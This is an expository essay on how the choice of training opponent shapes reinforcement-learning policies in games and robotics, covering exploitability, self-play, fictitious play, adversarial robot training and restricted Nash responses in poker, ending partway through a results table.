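# Training against suboptimal opponents: how the choice of training partner shapes a learned policy

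## What it means to train against an opponent that is not optimal

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. If the task is a contest, such as chess, poker or one drone chasing another, the program needs an opponent to train against. The opponent's moves determine which situations come up and which actions earn reward in them, so the same learning program can develop very different habits depending on the opponent it trains against.

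Nobody can compute perfect play for chess or Go, so in games of that size every training opponent is suboptimal, and the designer has to decide what kind and degree of imperfection to use. Epstein (1994), in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, compared several kinds of competitive training for programs that learn board games, examined what happens when the trainer makes mistakes, and favoured practice at many levels of play.

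### One small game

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out exactly. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner of a round gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A round has only one situation, so a policy here is three probabilities, one for each action.

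If an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, a learner that always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round.

| Learner's policy | Average against the rock-heavy opponent | Average against its worst opponent | Worst opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | Always paper |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | Always scissors |
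| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 | Always rock |
| One third each (uniform) | 0 | 0 | Any opponent |

Any mixture of the three moves earns a weighted average of the first three rows, so nothing beats always playing paper. That makes it the best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against one given opponent. It also loses every round to an opponent that always plays scissors. Uniform play earns 0 against the rock-heavy opponent and 0 against everyone else, because whatever the other player does, a third of the rounds are wins and a third are losses. (Mixtures of the two policies buy some of the profit at some of the risk.)

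Always playing paper has an expected payoff equal to the opponent's probability of playing rock minus its probability of playing scissors, since paper against paper is a tie. The policy therefore wins on average against any opponent that plays rock even slightly more often than scissors, and loses on average if the opponent plays scissors more often.

### A fixed opponent is part of the environment

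To the learner, the rock-heavy opponent is equivalent to a slot machine with three levers that pay 0, +0.25 and −0.25 on average. The learner can't tell from the payouts that another player is involved. As long as the opponent's policy stays the same, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

The same reduction works for long games. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, write it out. Let $s$ be the current situation (the "state"), $a$ the learner's action, $b$ the opponent's action, and $\sigma(b \mid s)$ the probability that the fixed opponent picks $b$ in $s$. The game itself has a reward $r(s,a,b)$ and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ of moving to the next state $s'$. Averaging over the opponent's moves gives a reward and a transition rule that no longer mention the opponent:

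$$\tilde r(s,a)=\sum_b \sigma(b\mid s)\,r(s,a,b)$$

$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \sigma(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

For paper against the rock-heavy opponent the first line is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25, as before. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in a world with fixed rules, and standard methods solve it. One of them, value iteration, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and improves that estimate over and over:

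$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, reduces the weight of later rewards. The estimates converge, and a policy that takes the highest-valued action in every state is then a best response to $\sigma$. The learner does not need to know $\sigma$ in advance. In practice, it estimates the values from the results of the many games it plays.

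A fixed opponent follows a rule that doesn't change, but its moves can still depend on what the learner does. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 programs ("bots") from two tournaments in which each match ran for 1,000 rounds. One bot, CopyBot, always plays whatever beats its opponent's previous move. For a learner facing CopyBot, the state is the learner's own last move. If the learner has just played rock, CopyBot will play paper, so the learner should play scissors. CopyBot then plays rock, the learner plays paper, CopyBot plays scissors, and the learner returns to rock. This rotation wins every round after the first. This best response takes some planning because each move sets up the next one. It is fragile in the same way as always playing paper, because the same collection contains a bot designed to exploit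 rotations.

An opponent's move counts therefore don't fully reveal its policy. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent that has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If the rounds are independent, scissors is the best response and earns about 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35 per round. But an opponent that plays rock, paper, scissors in strict rotation has the same equal counts as a uniformly random player, even though anyone who notices the order can beat it every time.

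The opponent's cards are hidden in poker, but a fixed opponent still turns the two-player game into a single-agent problem, as Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) explain in *AlphaExploitem*. The agent cannot see the whole state, and the rules of the problem differ from opponent to opponent. A learner that remembers earlier hands can use them to work out which opponent it is facing.

The reduction fails if the opponent is also learning, because each of its updates changes the learner's environment. Even when the reduction holds, the learner gets no practice against other strategies. Nothing in the slot machine represents an opponent that always plays scissors, so more practice on it would not teach the learner to guard against one. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that pursue and evade each other, describes how policies trained against static or scripted opponents often fit a narrow range of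 behaviour and do badly against strategies they have not met.

### Optimal, exploitable, robust

A best response needs a named opponent. An optimal policy does not: in a two-player zero-sum game it is the policy with the best guaranteed score against every possible opponent, and game theorists also call it a minimax policy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definitions. If $v(\pi,\rho)$ is the learner's average score when it plays $\pi$ and the opponent plays $\rho$, the best guaranteed score, or value of the game, is

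$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\min_{\rho}v(\pi,\rho)$$

and the exploitability of a policy is how far its score falls below that value against its worst opponent:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\rho}v(\pi,\rho)$$

A policy is suboptimal if its exploitability is above zero. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and uniform play is the only equilibrium, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes. Uniform play has exploitability 0, and always playing paper has exploitability 1, the maximum. The rock-heavy opponent has exploitability 0.25, which is the average amount the paper player wins against it.

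An optimal policy can earn less than one that exploits its opponents' mistakes. In Lanctot and colleagues' population, uniform play averaged 0 over 1,000 rounds. The best bot, Greenberg, which predicts its opponents' moves from the history of the match, averaged +288, and no bot in the population beat it by more than about 4. Always playing paper, which works well against the rock-heavy opponent, averaged −613.5. Murgoci and colleagues make a similar point about poker: equilibrium play is safe but gives up the extra winnings available against a flawed opponent.

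Exploitability is an exact measure, but nobody can calculate it for big games. The full two-player, no-limit version of Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore hold the policy fixed and train an adversary against it, which is the single-agent reduction again with the roles swapped. The adversary's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, since a better adversary might win more. Their results for Leduc poker, a game small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, show that a match against a strong opponent can miss most of a policy's weakness. A policy from a standard learning algorithm lost 0.72 a game to a near-optimal program, but its worst opponents could take about 2.4 a game, averaged over the two seats. That is slightly more than a player choosing moves at random would lose to its own worst opponents.

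Robustness is how well a policy performs against opponents trained or chosen to defeat it. Generalisation is how well it performs with partners or on tasks it did not meet in training. A policy can generalise without being robust. For example, always playing paper wins on average against any opponent that plays more rock than scissors, including opponents the learner has never seen, but it loses every round to an opponent that always plays scissors. Murgoci and colleagues measured generalisation in the usual way, by setting aside a pool of hand-written poker opponents and using them only for testing.

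Some board games, such as noughts and crosses, end in a draw when both sides play perfectly. Performance in these games can be split into reliability, the share of games a player does not lose, and power, the share it wins. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses have 100% reliability and 0% power against each other. Against a weaker player, maximising reliability can reduce power. For example, a minimax player never enters a position that a perfect opponent could win, even if its actual opponent always blunders there, so it never loses but misses some wins. Both measures depend on the opponents in the test, so a figure for power means little unless the opponents are known.

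### Two meanings of "target policy"

In discussions of training partners, "target policy" can mean the behaviour of the opponent, or class of opponents, that the learner will meet once deployed. "Target opponent" is a safer name, because reinforcement learning textbooks use "target policy" for something else.

In textbooks, "target policy" is a term from off-policy learning, in which a program improves one policy using experience generated by a different policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the policy being learned the target policy and the one that generates the experience the behaviour policy. Both policies belong to the learner. For example, a learner facing the rock-heavy opponent might mostly play paper but make a random move every tenth round to keep checking the alternatives. That mix of moves is its behaviour policy, and the "always paper" strategy it is working out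 is its target policy. The target opponent, by contrast, is the opponent the learner will face after training ends.

The real opponent may not resemble the training opponent. If the designer trains against the 50–25–25 opponent and the real one plays 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, always playing paper loses 0.25 a round on average.

### Three ways to be suboptimal

Opponents with exploitability above zero vary widely. Some play weakly, such as a bot that always plays rock or a poker player that bets on every hand. Murgoci and colleagues wrote a set of weak poker opponents by hand for training, some too aggressive and some too cautious.

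Other opponents play well but sometimes make mistakes. A simple model of such an opponent follows a strong policy on nine moves out of ten and picks a random legal move on the tenth. The learner then sees mostly good play, but the mistakes lead to positions that two perfect players would never reach.

An opponent can also beat a particular learner while losing to ordinary players. This is possible because winning need not be transitive. A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the tournament population, always playing scissors averaged −648 over 1,000 rounds, worse than always playing rock or always playing paper, but it would still win every round against a learner that always plays paper. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in Go, with trained adversaries that beat the superhuman program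 KataGo but lose to human amateurs. Unlike weak play or occasional error, this kind of suboptimality depends on the learner as well as the opponent, so the same opponent may be harmless to a different learner.

Exploitability measures how badly a player does against its worst possible opponent, so it can rate a strong player with one weakness the same as a very poor player. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a chess player can be, though the first is obviously better. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs to find the weakness. The difference between the two programs matters when choosing a training opponent, because one that resigns on move one would teach the learner almost nothing about chess.

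### The choice of training partner

Experiments often compare several training partners. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), for instance, compares training against the learner's current self, saved earlier versions of it, and one fixed strategy in the card game Big 2. A designer broadly has five options. The first is to use the strongest opponent available, in the hope that a policy that does well against it will do well against anyone. The second, if the likely opponent is known, is to build a model of that opponent and train the best response to it. The third is to use a skilled player that sometimes errs, so the learner faces good play but also has mistakes to exploit. The fourth is to use an opponent near the learner's own level, which self-play supplies automatically, so that games are close enough for both good and bad moves to affect the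 result. The fifth is to draw opponents from a varied population, so that the learner doesn't train against only one opponent's habits.

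## The case for training against the strongest possible opponent

People who favour training against the strongest opponent start from the fact that a policy does at least as well against every other opponent as it does against its worst one. A designer who trains against a weaker opponent has to guess which weaknesses the eventual opponent will look for, and a wrong guess leaves some of them unfixed. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that releases a game-playing program. Attackers can hold the program fixed and train an opponent against it for as long as they like, so the company should release the policy with the highest worst-case score.

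### What the minimax guarantee promises

With $v(\pi,\rho)$ for the learner's average score and $v^*$ for the best guaranteed score, as before, let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the learner and $\rho^*$ an optimal policy for the opponent. Then, for every $\pi$ and every $\rho$,

$$v(\pi,\rho^*)\;\le\; v(\pi^*,\rho^*)=v^*\;\le\; v(\pi^*,\rho)$$

The right half means that a learner playing $\pi^*$ is guaranteed to average at least $v^*$ against any opponent. The left half means that no policy can guarantee more, because every policy averages at most $v^*$ against $\rho^*$. A pair of policies that satisfies both halves is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing policy alone.

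The guarantee assumes two players with exactly opposed interests. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that an equilibrium exists if each player also has a finite number of options. The guarantee also requires that the learner has found $\pi^*$ itself, not an approximation, and that it plays the same game it trained on. The guarantee does not cover an opponent who has a move that the training game left out.

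The guaranteed score can also be low. Guo and colleagues note that they cannot promise any particular win rate, because the value depends on the game. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a lopsided contest between two simulated humanoids, the policy they trained for one side won only 24% of its games against the policy they trained for the other. If that pair is close to equilibrium, no policy for that side can guarantee much more than 24%.

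This argument holds only if the training opponent changes with the learner and keeps looking for its current weaknesses. A fixed opponent can fail to expose those weaknesses even if it plays optimally. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal opponent plays uniformly at random, and every policy scores 0 on average against it. A learner trained only against that opponent would have no reason to prefer uniform play to always playing rock, which has exploitability 1.

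### Self-play and fictitious play

The obvious scheme, which alternates between training a best response to the learner and training the learner against that response, can cycle forever. Guo and colleagues show this in matching pennies, where each player picks heads or tails, the first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the first player always picks heads, the second learns to pick tails. The first then switches to tails, the second to heads, and so on. Each new policy beats the one it trained against, but neither player gets closer to the optimal policy of picking each side half the time.

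Self-play gives both sides the same policy, updates one side by reinforcement learning, copies the result to the other, and repeats until each side wins about half the games. It needs no expert, and the opponent improves as the learner does. But an even record against oneself is weak evidence of quality, since two players that always play rock also have one. Many implementations therefore add older saved versions of the learner as opponents, so the learner still gets some practice against strategies it no longer uses.

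Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, uses the whole history. In each round, each player picks the best response to the average of everything the other has played so far. If $n_t(b)$ is the number of times the opponent has played $b$ in the first $t$ rounds, and $r(a,b)$ is the payoff for playing $a$ against $b$, the next action is

$$a_{t+1}\in\arg\max_a\;\frac{1}{t}\sum_b n_t(b)\,r(a,b)$$

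Suppose both players open with rock and repeat their last move whenever it ties for best. They play rock once, then paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on.

| Rounds played | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 0.30 | 1 |
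| 19 | 10 / 3 / 6 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 31 | 10 / 15 / 6 | 0.16 | 1 |

The average policy approaches uniform play, while the latest policy always plays a single predictable move that some opponent beats every time. The average is therefore the safe policy to keep, but plain self-play discards it and keeps the latest policy.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. In the example above, exploitability falls roughly as $0.8/\sqrt{t}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate was $1/\sqrt{t}$ for all such games. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example relied on an adversary choosing how to break ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gave a ten-action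 game in which no ties occur after the first round and the averages still converge only as $t^{-1/3}$.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that for every whole number $k \ge 2$ there is a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the two players' combined exploitability shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds in their 20-action game and 256 times as many in their 76-action game. They constructed these games to be hard, so ordinary games may behave much better. Still, a proof that a method eventually converges gives a designer very little idea of how close a particular training run has come to equilibrium.

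Some variants of fictitious play have stronger results. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that a continuous-time version converges at rate $1/T$, and that Heinrich and colleagues extended fictitious play to games with many successive moves, as fictitious self-play. Abernethy and colleagues note that outside zero-sum games, the averages do not always converge to an equilibrium.

### Backgammon

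Early success in backgammon made self-play look practical. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate White's chance of winning from any position. The network chose the moves for both sides, taking the highest estimate for White and the lowest for Black. After each move, the learning rule shifted earlier estimates towards the newest one, and at the end of the game it used the actual result in place of a new estimate. Tesauro gave the network the raw board and no strategic hints.

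Tesauro was not confident that training a network through self-play would work. In full backgammon the best move depends on how the opponent plays, so a network adapting to its own play might get stuck in what he called "self-consistent but non-optimal strategies". To check, he trained comparable networks to copy the moves of human experts. In the simplest endgames, the self-play networks caught up with the expert-trained ones once they were large enough. In longer races they did almost as well, on a test that Tesauro thought favoured the expert-trained networks. In the full game they did better than the expert-trained networks, and were clearly better than the commercial programs of the day.

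The self-play program became known as TD-Gammon. Its predecessor, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games using hand-crafted features, and according to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* it won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. The 1992 experiment therefore compared self-play with a serious rival method, imitation, but the imitating networks learned from a fixed set of positions, without an opponent. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can get far without a teacher, but much weaker evidence on whether self-play beats practice against an expert.

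Self-play may also work unusually well in backgammon. Pollack and Blair produced a competitive player even without reinforcement learning. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, played it against a slightly mutated copy, and changed the weights if the copy won. The dice probably help, since they force both sides into positions that neither would have chosen. In a game without dice, self-play would need another source of that variety.

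### An adversary that pushes the robot

Robots often have no opponent in the ordinary sense. A designer who trains a walking robot in simulation worries that the real floor will be slipperier or the real body heavier. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat such differences as extra forces on the robot: unexpected friction, for instance, acts like a push against the direction of motion. Listing everything that might differ is hopeless, so they train a second agent to find the pushes that do the most harm. The method goes like this:

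1. Start the learner and the adversary with random policies.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the simulation with both acting at every time step, and update the learner to increase its total reward. Repeat for a set number of updates.
3. Hold the learner fixed. Run the simulation again and update the adversary, whose reward is the learner's reward with the sign reversed.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies settle.

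The designer decides where the adversary can push and how hard. In the tests, it could push the middle of a pendulum balanced on a cart, the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a two-legged walker, or the torso and feet of a "half-cheetah", a flat two-legged runner. Pinto and colleagues expected a learner to overfit to an adversary that never changed, so the adversary keeps learning too. They also warn against giving it too much force, because the robot learns nothing from an adversary that can always knock it over.

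The adversaries learned sensible strategies. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed it in the direction it was already moving, because pushing against the motion would have let the learner slow down and recover. In the hopper task, the adversary pushed the hopper sideways in mid-air and reduced the foot's grip on the ground.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without one. They trained at one standard mass and friction, then changed these in testing. With a heavier or lighter body, the adversarially trained policies kept significantly more of their reward. When friction changed, the ordinary policies' performance fell sharply, while that of the adversarially trained policies fell less. When mass and friction changed together, in tests on the hopper and half-cheetah,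 the adversarially trained policies performed better for most combinations.

Adversarial training made the policies more robust with little or no loss of performance under normal conditions. The best half-cheetah policy scored 5,444 with adversarial training and 5,093 without it, and the best walker policy scored 5,854 with it and 5,418 without. On the hopper and a swimming robot, the best adversarially trained policy scored about 1% lower than the best policy trained without an adversary.

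The mass and friction tests are encouraging because the adversary never changed either quantity during training, so the policies had learned something that carried over to new conditions. But the training and tests were all in simulation, and the comparison was with policies trained without an adversary. The results therefore support training against disturbances, but they don't show that the worst disturbances train a policy better than milder or random ones.

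### Instability in a one-dimensional system

Like the alternating scheme in matching pennies, robust adversarial training pits each agent against the latest version of the other. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined what this does in linear-quadratic control, about the simplest setting in control theory. Their example has a single number $x_t$ as its state, which the learner tries to keep near zero with an input $u_t$ while the adversary applies a disturbance $w_t$:

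$$x_{t+1}=2.7\,x_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t$$

Each agent responds in proportion to the state, with $u_t=-Kx_t$ and $w_t=-Lx_t$, so each has one number to learn. Substituting these in gives

$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)\,x_t$$

The state decays to zero if the multiplier in brackets is between −1 and 1, and grows without bound if it is outside that range. The learner's cost at each step is $x_t^2+u_t^2-2.07\,w_t^2$. The last term penalizes the adversary for the force it uses; without it, the adversary could push without limit. At equilibrium, $K\approx-5.50$ and $L\approx0.88$, and the multiplier is 0.36, well within the stable range.

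Suppose training starts at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$. The multiplier is 0.63, so the system is stable and the starting point looks reasonable. If the adversary then trains while the learner stays fixed, $L$ climbs, and once it passes about 2.47 the multiplier exceeds 1 and the state grows without bound. The adversary has no best response, because it can always do better by increasing $L$ further.

A more robust start at $K=-6.6$ stays stable through this phase, and the adversary settles at $L\approx-2.56$. But when the learner then trains against that fixed adversary, the system becomes unstable again. The adversary's push is proportional to the state, and the learner's cost falls when the adversary uses more force, so the learner can lower its cost by letting the state grow. The learner has overfit to a fixed opponent, and exploiting a real flaw in that opponent ruins the controller.

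Zhang and colleagues give a version that works, but the learner must start from a policy that can already withstand the worst disturbance. The learner then takes one small step at a time, and the adversary retrains fully after each step. They prove, for linear systems only, that this converges to the equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. They also give a way to repair a starting policy that fails this requirement, and in their example the repaired version of $K=-4.6$ trains successfully.

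Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and that an adversary that is too strong can reduce the policy's robustness. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, respond by making the adversary less rational early in training, and other designers use several adversaries at once. Both approaches depart from pure worst-case training.

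### PATROL

Guo and colleagues kept the worst-case aim but changed the search. Their method, PATROL, trains a small population of policies for each side, two per side in the main experiments. Each policy trains for a while against the strongest opponent in the other side's population. At the end, all the policies play each other, and PATROL returns the strongest on each side. The aim is to close the gap between what the learner gets against its strongest available opponent and what the opponent concedes to the strongest available learner. At equilibrium the two are equal.

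PATROL reached the equilibrium in all seven toy games it was tested on, including matching pennies, where the equilibria are known. Counting each player separately, the best of the self-play and fictitious-play baselines settled on a fixed policy in only 5 of 14 cases. Further tests used robot contests, a version of Pong, and the strategy game StarCraft II. In StarCraft II, a self-play policy won 50% of games against its own training counterpart but only 26% against PATROL's. PATROL's policy won 52% against its own counterpart and 76% against the self-play one.

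Guo and colleagues also used two published attack methods to train new adversaries against the finished policies. On average, these adversaries did no better against a PATROL policy than its own training counterpart did, as one would expect near an equilibrium. Against self-play policies, they did better than the counterpart. In a sumo contest between four-legged robots, the training methods were hard to tell apart.

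The paper also has a theorem that PATROL converges to an approximate equilibrium, and I would put less weight on it.

Guo and colleagues state the theorem for games whose scores lack the regular curvature that such proofs normally rely on, but one step of the proof uses an inequality that can fail without that curvature. The theorem also assumes a smooth score function, and they say that the guarantee does not extend to turn-based games such as Go and poker. The experiments, which cover two kinds of attack, are better evidence than the theorem.

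### Close to optimal

Every large system in this line of work ends up with an approximation $\hat\pi$ in place of the exact solution $\pi^*$. By the definition of exploitability, what remains of the guarantee is

$$v(\hat\pi,\rho)\;\ge\; v^*-\text{exploitability}(\hat\pi)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

The guarantee from worst-case training weakens gradually, which gives the approach some support. A policy with exploitability 0.01 gives up at most 0.01 a game to any opponent. But it is hard to know how exploitable a large system is, and skill is a poor guide, as the earlier results from Leduc poker and Go show.

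### Mistakes that go unpunished

Even an exactly optimal policy may earn no more than $v^*$ against a very bad opponent, as with uniform play in rock-paper-scissors.

An optimal policy profits from some of its opponent's mistakes without having to detect them. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, the optimal policy would still play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and it would win every round in which the opponent picked the fourth move. It would gain nothing from an opponent that played rock too often, because rock is a good move and the mistake is only in how often the opponent plays it. To profit from that mistake, the policy would have to play paper more often and give up its worst-case guarantee.

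A designer who expects attackers can reasonably give up the profit from exploiting opponents' mistakes in exchange for safety. That trade is harder to justify if the likely opponents are known, make the same mistakes every time, and cannot retrain against the learner.

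## The case for training against the opponent one expects to meet

If a designer knows who the learner will face, a policy trained for that opponent can win far more than one trained to do well against everyone. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the difference in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. One of their test programs, A60, was a failed experiment with serious weaknesses. A near-optimal policy beat it by 93 millibets a hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the bet size in the first two betting rounds. A policy designed to beat A60 won 2,170 millibets a hand, nearly three times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand.

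The near-optimal policy won its 93 millibets without adapting to A60. Winning more required adjusting its play to A60's habits. A policy tailored this way has its own weaknesses, but they reduce its winnings only against an opponent that can exploit them.

### Naming a target class

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, set a standard for learners of this kind. They consider players who repeat a small game many times and see each other's moves. The designer names a target class, meaning a set of policies that the opponent may be using. For two players, the learner must meet three requirements with high probability after an initial period of exploration:

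- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in the class, its average payoff is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of what the best response to that opponent would earn.
- Auto-compatibility: when both players use the same learning algorithm, no other outcome would be better for one without being worse for the other.
- Safety: against any opponent at all, its average payoff is at least the best guaranteed score minus $\varepsilon$.

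Auto-compatibility asks nothing extra in a zero-sum game. It matters in games that leave room for cooperation.

The class of opponents has to be limited because an opponent could otherwise behave differently after every possible history of play, and its past moves would then reveal nothing about its next one. The learner gets an exploration period because some early moves do permanent damage. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect, one opponent might cooperate until the learner first defects, and another might cooperate until the learner first cooperates. Both then defect forever. Any first move spoils the learner's chances against one of them, so Powers and colleagues judge the learner only on what it can still achieve after exploring.

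A rival who knows the target class can design an opponent outside it. Powers and colleagues reply that the safety requirement limits the damage in adversarial games, and that in other games a rival who adapts to the learner may cooperate with it. But the criterion guarantees only the minimum against opponents outside the class, so much depends on how well the learner's designer chose the class.

A wider class of opponents also takes longer to learn. One algorithm by Powers and colleagues targets opponents whose next move depends only on the last $k$ rounds. CopyBot, which responds only to the previous move, is such an opponent with $k=1$. The algorithm counts what the opponent does after each recent history and works out the best response to those frequencies. A round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so the algorithm has 9 histories to learn about when $k=1$, 81 when $k=2$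 and 729 when $k=3$. In their tests on a large collection of two-player games, $k=2$ did slightly better than $k=1$ but needed much more training.

### Building a sparring partner from recorded play

Johanson and colleagues built their opponent models by counting. Fixed-bet hold'em has about $9\times10^{17}$ states, so they first grouped similar hands to get a smaller game with about $6.45\times10^{9}$. They then went through every decision the opponent had made in the recorded hands. If the opponent had been in situation $I$ a total of $n(I)$ times and had chosen action $a$ on $n(I,a)$ of them, the model's probability for that action was

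$$\hat\sigma(a\mid I)=\frac{n(I,a)}{n(I)}$$

The model calls in situations that never came up. The finished model is a fixed opponent, so a learner can practise against it for any number of hands. Johanson and colleagues could calculate the best response directly in this smaller game.

The experiments typically used 5 million recorded hands, though 1 million gave reasonable results. The best data came from matches between the opponent and a trivial player that called and raised with equal probability, because this player led the opponent into a wide range of situations. Matches against sensible players needed far more hands to cover the same situations.

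The best responses won heavily against their intended opponents and did badly against most others. The policy built for A60 lost to all seven other programs in the test, by an average of 472 millibets a hand. Although A60 was weak, it beat every best response that Johanson and colleagues had built for another program. Even a slight mismatch reduced winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method, run for different lengths of time, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 millibets a hand against S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239.

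### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' remedy was to train against an opponent that follows the model only part of the time. They give the example of a designer who has a good model of last year's program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. The other 25% could be anything. Training then works like this:

1. Before each hand, a biased coin that the learner cannot see comes up heads with probability $p$.
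2. On heads, the opponent plays the whole hand according to the model $\sigma$. On tails, it plays freely and tries to do the learner as much harm as possible.
3. The learner and the free part of the opponent both keep adjusting until neither can improve.

The learner's final policy is a restricted Nash response. With $v(\pi,\rho)$ for the learner's average score, as before, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[\,p\,v(\pi,\sigma)+(1-p)\min_{\rho}v(\pi,\rho)\Big]$$

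At $p=0$ this is the optimal policy, and at $p=1$ it is the best response to the model. The worst-case score $\min_\rho v(\pi,\rho)$ equals $v^*$ minus the policy's exploitability, so for $p$ above zero the same policy also solves

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[\,v(\pi,\sigma)-\frac{1-p}{p}\,\text{exploitability}(\pi)\Big]$$

The learner accepts another point of exploitability only if it earns at least $(1-p)/p$ more points against the model. That minimum is one point at $p=0.5$ and a ninth of a point at $p=0.9$.

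Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. This follows from the second formula, because a policy that earned more at no greater risk would have a higher total. A designer can therefore find the best policy for a given level of risk by varying $p$.

Take the rock-heavy opponent again (50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors).

| Value of $p$ | Learner's policy | Average against the model | Average against its worst opponent |
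| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | +1/6 | −1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | +1/4 | −1 |

The learner first gives up scissors, which loses to the model on average, and plays paper in its place. This earns 1/6 against the model and adds 1/3 to exploitability, or half a point of profit for each point of risk. The price of risk falls to one half at $p=2/3$, so the learner switches there. Giving up rock as well earns only another 1/12 and adds 2/3 to the risk, a rate of one eighth, which becomes worthwhile at $p=8/9$. (At exactly 2/3 and 8/9, the policies on either side tie.)

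When $p$ is below 2/3, the free part of the opponent can fully offset the model's excess rock by playing more paper and scissors, so that all three moves are equally frequent overall. Once $p$ passes 2/3, the model alone plays rock in more than a third of all rounds, and the free part can no longer offset it.

A simpler scheme would choose at random before each round between uniform play and always paper. If it chooses paper a third of the time, the learner risks 1/3 but earns only 1/12 against the model, half as much as the restricted response earns for the same risk. Another shortcut is to train against a mixture of the model and an ordinary optimal opponent. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that this is a different and easier problem. This shortcut gives a poor answer in rock-paper-scissors because any mixture of the model and uniform play still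 contains more rock than scissors. The best response is therefore to play paper every time, even if the model makes up only 1% of the mixture.

### The poker results

Johanson and colleagues computed restricted responses to the same seven programs, choosing $p$ each time so that exploitability in the smaller game was close to 100 millibets a hand. For four of the targets, the table gives each policy's winnings against the target and then its average against the other seven programs in the test.

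| Target | Best response | Restricted response | Near-optimal policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A60 | +2,170 / −472 | +582 / +7 | +93 / +51 |
| A80 | +1,048 / −318 | +293 / +11 | +41 / +58 |
| PsOpti4 | +137 / −167 | +85 / +37 | +36 / +59 |
| S1399 | +118 / −30 | +112 / +50 | +68 / +54 |

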